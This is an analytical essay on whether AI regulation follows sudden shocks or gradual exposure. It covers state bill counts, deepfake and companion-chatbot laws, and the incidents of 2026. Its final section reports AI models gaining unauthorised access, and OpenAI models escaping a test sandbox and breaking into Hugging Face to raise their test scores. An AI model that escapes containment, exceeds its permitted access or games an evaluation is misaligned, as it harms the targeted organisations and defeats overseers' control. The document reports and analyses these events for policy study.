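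log(bills in year *t*) = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *after* + *d* × *after* × (years since the event)

Here *after* is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The number *a* sets the starting level and *b* is the growth rate before the event. A sudden jump makes *c* positive, and a change in the growth rate afterwards makes *d* differ from zero. If a shock raised activity, *c* should be positive, and *d* should be close to zero if the rise was permanent or negative if it faded. If institutions responded only to gradual exposure, *c* should be close to zero.

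MultiState's figures cannot be used for this test because they begin in 2023, after the launch, so there is no earlier trend to compare them with. The formula also has four unknowns, so it would fit even four well-placed data points perfectly, whatever their values. A useful test would need many more points, perhaps monthly counts going back several years.

Analysts also need to choose the date of the suspected break before they look at the data. If they try every date and report the largest break, they will often find an impressive one by chance. A comparison series would also help. If bills on chatbots jumped in 2023 and bills on self-driving cars did not, ChatGPT would be a more convincing explanation for the jump than a general rise in lawmaking.

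### How calendars create bursts

State legislatures don't sit all year, so a test has to allow for delays. ChatGPT appeared about a month before most states began their 2023 sessions, which left little time to draft bills. The large rise in 2024 could be a delayed response to ChatGPT. But legislators preparing for 2024 had also heard about GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement, so allowing for the delay makes it harder to tell which event they were responding to.

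The end of a legislative session also creates bursts. Plural Policy's *The AI Governance Watch April 2026* (2026) found 19 new AI laws in the last two weeks of March, when states with short sessions were finishing their work. AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026) cited the same tracker but mistakenly described the 19 laws as the total for the whole first quarter, which makes the pace of lawmaking look slower than it was.

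Legislative calendars may also explain an apparent decline in 2026. Brennen counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, and the number of states that had passed one fell from 39 to 29. He suggests that federal pressure may have discouraged some states, since President Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing officials to challenge state AI laws in court.

But Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. Texas alone passed 12 AI laws in 2025 by Stanford HAI's count, as many as the whole decline. Some or all of these four states could also be among the ten that dropped out. California, the most active state, passes many of its laws after July. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reported that the state's legislature sent the governor a large set of AI bills in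 September.

### Before and after ChatGPT

An independent analyst listed AI regulatory events between 2015 and 2025 and found that they rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT's launch to 1.00 a month afterwards. The counts are small. If the list covers all eleven years, these rates imply about 14 events before the launch and 37 after it.

Even 51 events are enough to rule out a constant rate, under which we would expect only about 14 of them in the last 37 months. But this doesn't rule out gradual exposure, which predicts growth. If regulatory events had increased smoothly by 50% a year since 2015, the averages before and after the launch would have been almost exactly the same as those the analyst found.

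The analyst also chose the events by hand, knowing when ChatGPT had appeared, and recent events are easier to find than old ones. Statistical tests of whether public attention led to regulation were inconclusive. The technology may have caused attention, news coverage and regulation to rise together.

Attention in Congress provides better evidence of a sudden change. Stanford HAI counted 5 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The count grew by an average of 29% a year from 2017 to 2022, and at that rate it would have reached about 23 in 2023 and 39 in 2025. This projection is rough because it relies on only two years of data, and a few large hearings can inflate a year's total. Even so, steady growth is a poor explanation for the increase in 2023.

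In theory, friction could turn steadily rising pressure into bursts of laws, but a jump in attention itself points to a shock. The witness counts therefore fit a sudden shock in 2023 better than gradual exposure, though they cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the warnings that followed it.

Across 75 countries, mentions of AI in legislative proceedings rose 21%, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024. They had grown more than ninefold since 2016, or about 32% a year on average. Growth in 2024 was therefore slower than the average since 2016, but identifying when growth was fastest would require figures for each year.

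### Work that began earlier

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff report in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that state legislators considered more than 150 bills on AI and algorithms between 2019 and 2022. They found 19 possible cases of AI bills that became law. That is about 38 bills and five laws a year, far below the later totals, but it shows that states were already legislating on AI before ChatGPT.

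Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, examined 63 federal documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020. They contained very little about events that revealed social or ethical harm. Most of the events and statistics concerned economic benefits and competition with other countries. Governments can therefore develop AI policy without a scandal, although the policy may then focus on promoting AI.

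Technical standards are the clearest example of work on a slow timetable. These detailed, usually voluntary documents describe how an organisation should do something, such as test a product or manage a risk. At Congress's request, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released two drafts of its AI Risk Management Framework in 2022 and the final version in January 2023. ChatGPT's influence is easier to see in the supplement on generative AI that NIST added in July 2024, after President Biden's executive order had asked for one.

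Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, set up a joint committee on AI in 2017. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, tells organisations how to manage their use of AI. It came out in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT, but the committee had started work on it well before the launch. Someone who knew only the publication dates could mistake this standard and NIST's framework for responses to ChatGPT.

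European standards bodies also began early, setting up a joint committee in 2021. In May 2023 the European Commission asked for standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act, with a deadline of April 2025. The committee missed it, and the delay became one of the Commission's reasons for postponing the duties on high-risk systems. By the deadline, experts had been working on the standards for about four years without a shock forcing them to rush, which counts against the argument that institutions mainly need time.

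### Laws for frontier developers

California and New York passed the first state laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, in 2025. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report on each new frontier model before releasing it. They must also tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or report within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*.

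No single accident led to SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill in September 2024 and then commissioned a report from experts, which came out in June 2025. He signed SB 53 in September 2025. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators had weakened the bill by removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer.

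New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes. Amendments in March 2026 limited its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

The two laws define serious harm as very large disasters. Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) reported the thresholds while both were still bills. California's was about 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, and New York's was more than 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The bills also had triggers that did not depend on mass harm. Developers would have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

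If institutions adapted gradually, they would learn from small incidents. A law with high reporting thresholds mainly collects reports of disasters, so it will give officials few chances to notice a worsening trend. The EU has a similar gap. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems would not cover the Hugging Face breach, because nothing physical was damaged. The Commission has recognised the problem in its guidelines for general-purpose models.

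Later laws have built on the first two. In 2026 Illinois legislators passed a bill that added yearly audits by outside experts, which California had dropped. They voted before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the breach cannot explain their decision. By October, three states had such laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. States seem to be legislating incrementally, each copying an existing law and changing part of it.

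### Strength and direction

A count treats SB 53 as equal to a law that sets up a study group. MultiState divided the 144 state laws of 2025 by what they required:

| Type of law | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No requirements, such as study groups | 27 | 19% |
| Requirements only for public bodies | 22 | 15% |
| Restrictions on deepfakes | 67 | 46% |
| Requirements for private AI developers or users | 28 | 20% |

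Only one law in five told companies how to develop or use AI, and MultiState considered most of those laws narrow.

Even a law aimed at the leading developers may demand little. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, so a company could publish a framework that committed it to almost nothing. The group also points out that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework. AEI, a conservative think tank, defends this approach, arguing that detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology, while published commitments at least give outsiders something to hold developers to.

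Some measures in the counts reduce regulation. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, for example, limits the state's power to restrict the use of computers and AI. Stanford HAI counted 25 federal AI regulations in 2023, 59 in 2024 and 58 in 2025. The total hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, although federal policy had turned towards deregulation. The 2025 total includes President Trump's order replacing Biden's AI policy and an export rule that his administration withdrew four months after its publication.

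Politicians also use these counts. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 state bills as evidence that companies faced fifty different sets of rules. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) replied that this misrepresented what states were doing, since only 136 of the 1,136 bills MultiState had counted by late November 2025 had become law. Jones (2026), writing for a technology trade association that wants a single national approach, made a similar complaint to Sacks's in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*.

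### Did the level of activity rise for good?

The figures fit a lasting rise better than a brief burst. Congress heard from fewer witnesses in 2025 than at the 2023 peak, but still more than five times as many as in 2022. State bills kept increasing, and the number of state laws jumped in 2024 and did not fall back. If legislators had reacted to ChatGPT and then lost interest, all three counts should have fallen back toward their earlier levels by 2025.

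A shock could have caused this by creating jobs working on AI that outlasted it. Legislatures formed AI committees, companies hired lobbyists, and campaigners wrote model bills. Peters and Hogwood found the same kind of persistence in American government organisations. If a shock did have this effect, both sides of the argument would be partly right, because institutions would have needed a shock to start taking AI seriously but could then have adapted in smaller steps.

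The level may also have stayed higher because developers kept releasing new models after 2022, renewing legislators' interest each year. Those releases may have kept public concern high in Pew's polls in the same way. The counts don't show whether the increase is a lasting effect of ChatGPT or a continuing effect of later releases. Three years is also a short time from which to judge whether any change is permanent.

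State legislatures will soon provide another test. Most had finished their 2026 sessions when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, so their main response should come in 2027. A general rise in AI bills would be weak evidence that they were responding to the breach, because the number was already growing. A sudden increase in bills on containing models or reporting security breaches, without a similar increase in other AI bills, would be much stronger evidence.

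## Scandals that led to narrow AI laws

It is easier to tell what prompted lawmakers to act when a shock involves a single kind of harm. Since 2023, several such scandals have led to rules against the harm involved and little else. The lag in this table is the time from the event to the date when officials issued the measure, signed it or brought it into force.

| Event | Measure | Lag | Earlier work |
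|---|---|---|---|
| Robocall imitating President Biden, January 2024 | US ruling on AI voices, February 2024 | 18 days | Official inquiry from November 2023 |
| Sexual deepfakes of Texas schoolgirls, October 2023 | TAKE IT DOWN Act, May 2025 | 19 months | State laws and failed federal bills |
| Lawsuit over a Florida boy's death, October 2024 | California's companion-chatbot law, October 2025 | 12 months | No bill until January 2025 |
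| Sexualised images made by Grok, around January 2026 | EU ban on nudification apps, July 2026 | About 7 months | An amending law under negotiation, without the ban |
| Shootings and suicides linked to chatbots | None yet; prosecutors wrote to companies in December 2026 | – | Existing chatbot laws |

### The Biden robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, an automated call in a voice like President Biden's discouraged Democrats from voting. It reached thousands of people, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, announced that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law. Callers who use them therefore need the recipient's consent, with a few exceptions.

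The FCC had nearly reached this position before the robocall. Its ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), notes that the agency had said in an inquiry the previous November that the law seemed to cover cloned voices. On 16 January, days before the robocall, 26 state attorneys general asked the agency to confirm this, and nobody who commented disagreed. The FCC also cited reports from 2023 of scammers imitating people's relatives. The robocall may have brought the ruling forward by some weeks, but it probably did not change its content.

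The FCC also did not rely on the ruling to punish this call. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Two FCC Actions on AI* (2024) notes that the agency's later penalty notice did not find a breach of the 1991 law's rules. The FCC based its case on the false caller ID.

### Sexual deepfakes of teenagers

A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. In October 2023 a pupil at a high school in Aledo, Texas, made deepfake nudes of nine girls and spread them on Snapchat. The Texas Tribune's *A Texas teen was the victim of fake AI nudes* (2025) reports that the mother of one of the girls, Elliston Berry, then 14, contacted Senator Ted Cruz's office in December and got a reply in April. The Snapchat accounts stayed up until Cruz told his staff to call the company.

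He then sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which closely matches that grievance. It makes publishing intimate images, real or fake, without consent a federal crime and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim complains. President Trump signed it in May 2025, and platforms had another year to set up a complaints process.

The bill needed more than a sympathetic victim to get through Congress. *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms—and Deepfake Abuse* (Chow, 2025) describes how it failed in December 2024, when Trump and Elon Musk turned Republicans against the spending deal that contained it. Cruz became chair of the Senate's commerce committee the next month. Melania Trump took up the cause in March, and Cruz's office considered her support crucial to getting time for a House vote. The House passed the bill by 409 votes to 2.

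In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of a more famous victim, the singer Taylor Swift, spread on X, where one post received more than 47 million views. Senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue. The Senate passed it that July, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

Even the successful act may have a loophole. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the act's criminal sections mention "digital forgeries" separately but its removal rules do not. A court could conclude that platforms don't have to remove AI fakes, although the act's definitions support the opposite reading.

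### Deaths linked to companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a companion chatbot, a program that simulates a friend or partner. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued its maker, Character.AI, and later testified for SB 243, a Californian bill that Senator Steve Padilla had introduced in January 2025. The bill was already well advanced in August, when the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, publicly alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. According to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Padilla's office, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about Raine, and both chambers approved the final bill in September by large majorities.

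SB 243 requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Families can sue companies that break the rules. Operators must also report every year to the state's suicide prevention office on how often they refer users to crisis services, according to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*. In this way, a law that followed a scandal may help officials notice gradual change. The reporting rules for frontier developers are much less useful for this because their thresholds for harm are high.

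*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) counted five chatbot laws nationwide in 2025, up from none in 2024, and linked the new interest to court cases and widely reported incidents. *The Chatbot Moment* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) lists the states as California, New York, New Hampshire, Utah and Maine. But the laws address different problems. Maine's mainly stops businesses from passing off a chatbot as a person, a problem that has little to do with suicide. Brennen counts only California's and New York's as companion-chatbot laws.

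Brennen found that by July 2026 legislators had introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots and enacted 14, eight in Republican-controlled states and six in Democratic-controlled ones. Most built on the California and New York laws. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists twelve states with such laws, including California and New York.

Imitation explains part of this spread, but there were also new cases. By March 2026, 13 lawsuits had been filed, most of them by parents of children who had harmed themselves or tried to, and the Future of Privacy Forum found that the bills reflected many of the same complaints. But most of the proposed safeguards begin only after a user is in distress, and none of the bills would require a chatbot to end a dangerous conversation automatically.

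### Grok and the European ban

Around the start of 2026, users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The European Union responded by banning "nudification" apps, which make such images, along with AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban became law on 27 July 2026 and has applied since 2 December. It was part of the same amendment that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

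The amendment's drafts are unusually good evidence that a scandal changed a law. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal contained no ban on nudification. The European Parliament and national governments added one after the scandal. Britain had already announced plans for a similar ban in December 2025, so the idea predated the scandal. The EU could also act quickly because it was already negotiating the amendment and wanted to finish before the high-risk duties took effect in August. Without that deadline, a separate law on nudification might have taken years.

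### What the laws have in common

All four scandals involved people the public could picture, and each led to a remedy that could be stated in one sentence. CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law* argues that deepfake bills pass when the harm is concrete, the victims are identifiable and existing law provides a model. A legislator can add fake images to a "revenge porn" law without deciding how to regulate AI.

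Broad AI bills have done worse than narrow ones. Gluck and colleagues found that seven chatbot bills passed at least one chamber in 2025 and five became law. About two dozen bills covered "high-risk" AI decisions, such as those on jobs or loans, and none became a new stand-alone law. In 2026 Colorado cut back its broad 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination.

Weak opposition also seems common, but sponsors partly create it by keeping a bill narrow. An AI advocacy group told Chow that technology companies accepted the TAKE IT DOWN Act largely because it did not change Section 230, the law that shields platforms from lawsuits over what users post. More than 100 organisations endorsed the act, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress’s Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* (2025), though 12 civil liberties and other groups warned that it could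 suppress lawful speech.

Opponents of California's chatbot law included some technology and child-protection groups, according to SiliconANGLE's *California introduces new child safety law aimed at AI chatbots* (2025). On the day he signed it, Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which he thought might lead to a ban on children's use of chatbots. The same deaths prompted both bills, so the breadth of the restrictions probably mattered more here than the size of the shock.

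### Harms that led to no such law

These cases are easy to remember because laws followed them. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue compiled mostly from news reports, offers a comparison group. It contains more than a thousand entries, including these four, which were all widely reported:

| Incident | Identifiable victim? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, March 2018 | Yes: Elaine Herzberg | A pending federal bill on self-driving cars died at the end of that Congress |
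| Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition match, January 2020 | Yes: Robert Williams | A federal bill to halt such technology failed; Detroit changed its police rules in a 2024 settlement |
| A Belgian man killed himself after weeks of talking to a chatbot, reported in March 2023 | Partly: the press withheld his name | No chatbot law in any American state by the end of 2024 |
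| Fraudsters used deepfaked colleagues on a video call to steal about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup, January 2024 | A company | No deepfake law in Hong Kong, where it happened, within a year |

An identifiable victim is not enough to produce a law. Williams told his story publicly, and members of Congress introduced their bill the day after *The New York Times* published it. But the bill would have stopped federal agencies from using facial recognition altogether, which many police forces opposed. Detroit eventually agreed to a narrower rule against arresting people based on a match alone. The Arup fraud needed no new offence, because stealing money by deception was already a crime.

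The Belgian death is the most useful comparison because the harm was so similar to that in Setzer's case. The Belgian man was an anonymous adult, while Setzer was a child whose mother sued and campaigned under her own name. But by 2025 far more people were using chatbots and several families had come forward, so the two cases do not show which difference mattered. The earlier death may also have made legislators more willing to believe the later ones.

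Four hand-picked incidents can disprove a rule, but they can't show how often scandals lead to laws. A better test would be to take every incident in the database from one year, have people rate the victims and possible remedies without knowing whether a law followed, and then look for laws passed over the next three years. Even that would miss harms that journalists never reported, which probably include many that develop slowly.

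### Scandal or accumulated pressure?

Sexual deepfakes were an old problem by the time of the Aledo case. The Markup's *With AI, Anyone Can Be a Victim of Nonconsensual Porn* (2024) cites a count of nearly 15,000 deepfake videos online in 2019, 96% of them pornographic, and an estimate that people posted more than 143,000 new ones in 2023. The first figure is a total and the second covers a single year, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the harm had grown.

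The number of state laws grew with it. MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) traces them from Virginia and California in 2019 to Hawaii and Georgia in 2021, and describes an acceleration in 2023. Texas, Minnesota and New York passed laws that year before the Aledo pictures circulated, but Texas's law covered only videos, so it did not help Berry. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) found that the number of states with laws on sexual deepfakes rose from 32 to 45 in about six months of 2025. It also found that 82% of state deepfake laws passed since 2019 dated from 2024 or 2025.

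The state laws look more like a response to a growing harm than to any one scandal. Image generators had become cheap and easy to use, which led to more victims in more states, and each state could copy the last one's law. Gradual exposure explains Congress's response less well. A bill to criminalize sharing intimate images without consent was first introduced there in 2016, but despite nine years of rising harm, Congress did not pass such a law until the Aledo families found a powerful sponsor.

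Earlier work also explains most of the FCC's ruling, but much less of the nudification ban.

### A case still open

Twenty-one American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies on 3 December 2026 about chatbots and gun violence. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that the prosecutors cited a mass shooting in Canada and suicides in Florida and Texas. The Florida case, Setzer's, had already helped to pass California's law.

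The prosecutors asked that chatbots refuse to give information that could facilitate gun violence, and that they switch to a crisis procedure when a user mentions guns and shows violent or suicidal intent. They also asked that people review high-risk conversations and refer serious threats to the police or mental health teams, and that companies publish their firearm policies in one place and keep auditing them.

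These are requests to companies, not proposed laws, though Florida's attorney general is seeking legislation. He has accused OpenAI of facilitating a shooting at Florida State University and wants heavy fines for companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

If the earlier cases are a guide, legislatures will find the crisis procedure easiest to adopt, because several states already require one for suicidal users. Requiring companies to refer conversations to the police would be harder, because they would have to monitor private chats and judge which threats are real. Companies would probably resist fines for a chatbot's part in a crime most strongly. A state that adopted either police referrals or fines in 2027 would go well beyond the narrow remedies that followed the earlier scandals.

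## The incidents and warnings of 2026

The events of 2026 are a new test of how institutions respond to AI. Within six months, Anthropic revealed a model it considered too dangerous to release, OpenAI's models broke into another company, and people building the technology publicly warned about it. Unlike in 2022, governments already had testing institutes, draft laws and officials who specialised in AI. By early December, the events had drawn intense attention and led to several bills in Congress and many voluntary promises, but hardly any new enforceable rules.

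### Mythos and the measures of June

In April Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos was very good at finding flaws in computer code, a skill that could help attackers break into sensitive systems. The company said the model was too dangerous to release publicly (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes a smaller incident that Anthropic also disclosed, in which a copy of Mythos in use inside the company gained access it was not supposed to have. Anthropic found out after the model emailed one of its researchers.

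On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government review their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. This was a marked change for an administration that had spent its first year dismantling AI rules. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) gives several reasons for the change, including Mythos, evidence of other models getting around their guardrails, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

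Mythos was probably only part of the explanation. In February, two months before the disclosure, the head of an AI safety group told *The New York Times* that "the political winds have shifted", mainly because AI was becoming more capable. Gradual exposure would predict that shift. Trump had also recently backed away from an earlier safety order that Mythos had partly inspired, so the disclosure alone cannot explain why he signed this one.

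The government soon went further, and by 13 June it had imposed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had disabled both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it could not check users' nationality in real time. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government lifted the controls later in June.

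On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary order had become an involuntary licensing system.

These were probably the most forceful steps the US government took on AI model safety in 2026, and they came before the breach of Hugging Face. A technical finding about one model, not a public outcry, triggered the export controls. Officials could act on it within days because they already had the legal power, as Italy's data protection authority did in 2023. The alarm over Mythos may have made them more willing to use that power, but the case shows that a government can act quickly without waiting for a public shock.

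### The breach of Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them score higher on the test. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited.

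Many people called the breach a *warning shot*, an event short of catastrophe that shows, or is taken to show, that a catastrophe is possible. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) quotes Nate Soares, co-author of a book on extinction from AI, who thought it was a warning "to not make them smarter". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, was less alarmed. He pointed out that the skills that let models attack systems also help defend them, and that investors take OpenAI's stories about dangerous models to mean that the models are powerful. Other sceptics noted that OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test, so the result should not have been very surprising.

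The public learned of OpenAI's role only because the company chose to reveal it. California's and New York's laws on frontier models did not require a report, because the harm fell far below their thresholds. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said the version the legislature originally passed would have required a report, and blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change. If he is right, companies helped weaken a rule that would have alerted officials to smaller incidents.

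More disclosures followed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by the end of September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident during testing. The September warnings therefore came after a series of incidents, which fits the finding that several events together are more likely than a single one to open a policy window.

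### The September warnings

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September in seven posts on X. He accused the AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and racing towards AI that could improve itself. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the posts had 169 million views within five days. Some of his former colleagues called them "broadly accurate", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

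Amodei then published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the breach of Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. So a shock and a faster underlying trend both mattered, even to a chief executive who follows the technology daily.

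His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

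Amodei also argued that the six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have made little sense. He said the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could not have learned much from them about controlling stronger ones. This is a useful objection to judging institutions only by how early they act, since an early response may be wasted if nobody yet knows how to use the time. The objection applies less to law than to research, because legislators could have set up reporting rules and inspectors in 2023 without knowing how to make a powerful model safe.

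OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies should pace frontier AI development, but said he meant progressing more slowly than they otherwise could, not "stopping". *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he told Fortune OpenAI was willing to coordinate a slowdown with its rivals.

Kahn wrote that warnings from current and former AI company employees dominated the news around the world for a week. They also changed the subject of the political debate. Until then, politicians discussing AI regulation had mostly talked about data centres, jobs, education, mental health and discrimination, and hardly ever about losing control of AI.

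### Bills in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act, one of several proposals before Congress, was introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in an emergency. Companies could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for ignoring such an order and up to $2 million a day for not having built the means to shut their models down.

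A bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which made it unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Another bipartisan bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. They first introduced it in September 2025, well before Mythos or the breach. As Kingdon's theory predicts, the shock drew attention to a solution that already existed.

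Hawley also announced a bill to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes the Senate hearing on 30 September where he presented it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that ordinary liability law and the existing ban on unfair business practices could already apply to AI agents that attack other systems. Criminal law would be harder to use, because prosecutors may have to prove intent. If courts applied existing law as Ohm suggested, a researcher who counted only new laws would miss that response to AI.

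None of these bills had become law by early December. In mid-September Roll Call found that none had enough support. Several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that week, even though the warnings were still leading the news.

### "Police yourselves"

President Trump called the September warnings a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had great power over the companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wanted to.

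Other members of the administration used the companies' warnings to argue against their request for regulation. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down without demanding rules in return, and Vice President JD Vance said that anyone building Frankenstein should stop, as Hashim and colleagues reported. Because the companies had called their own products dangerous, opponents of regulation could reply that the companies should stop making them. Opponents would not have had this argument if the warnings had come only from outsiders.

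That reply overlooks competition. Amodei wanted a coordinated slowdown because a company that slows down alone may lose customers and influence to rivals. But analysts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

Self-regulation became official policy on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of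 accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) points out that the accord mentions that laws might eventually be appropriate. On the same day, OpenAI launched a personal assistant and other products designed to act more independently.

The nuclear industry set up a common inspector to regulate itself after Three Mile Island, but the accord did not create one. The accord will be easier to judge once outside auditors have reported a serious problem and a company has either fixed or ignored it.

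### What took effect

This table lists the main measures that governments and companies put into practice or agreed on after the Mythos disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | US order on reviewing models before release | Voluntary on paper |
| June | US export controls on two Anthropic models | Binding, but lifted the same month |
| Early August | US framework for testing models | Voluntary on paper |
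| August | OpenAI's first pause and new security rules | Company decision |
| September | US-China dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | Agreement to talk |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI's second pause | Company decision |
| 29 September | White House accord | "Morally binding" |
| By 30 November | Outside evaluators at work inside Anthropic | Company decision |

The June order had already called for a system like the August framework, so the breach can at most have affected the framework's timing or details. The timing does make it look like a response, since Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported it on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Outsiders could not check the details, because the government had still not published the framework by 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.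 Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". That left-leaning think tank and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation agree that the government has more control over releases than its official documents suggest.

OpenAI's second pause has a clearer cause than its first. The company's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* says that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI later resumed training without access to the live internet. It also began to require one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company was responding to a much smaller incident than the breach, as we would expect if institutions adapt in small steps. But it responded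 two months after a large shock, when people around the world were watching for another failure.

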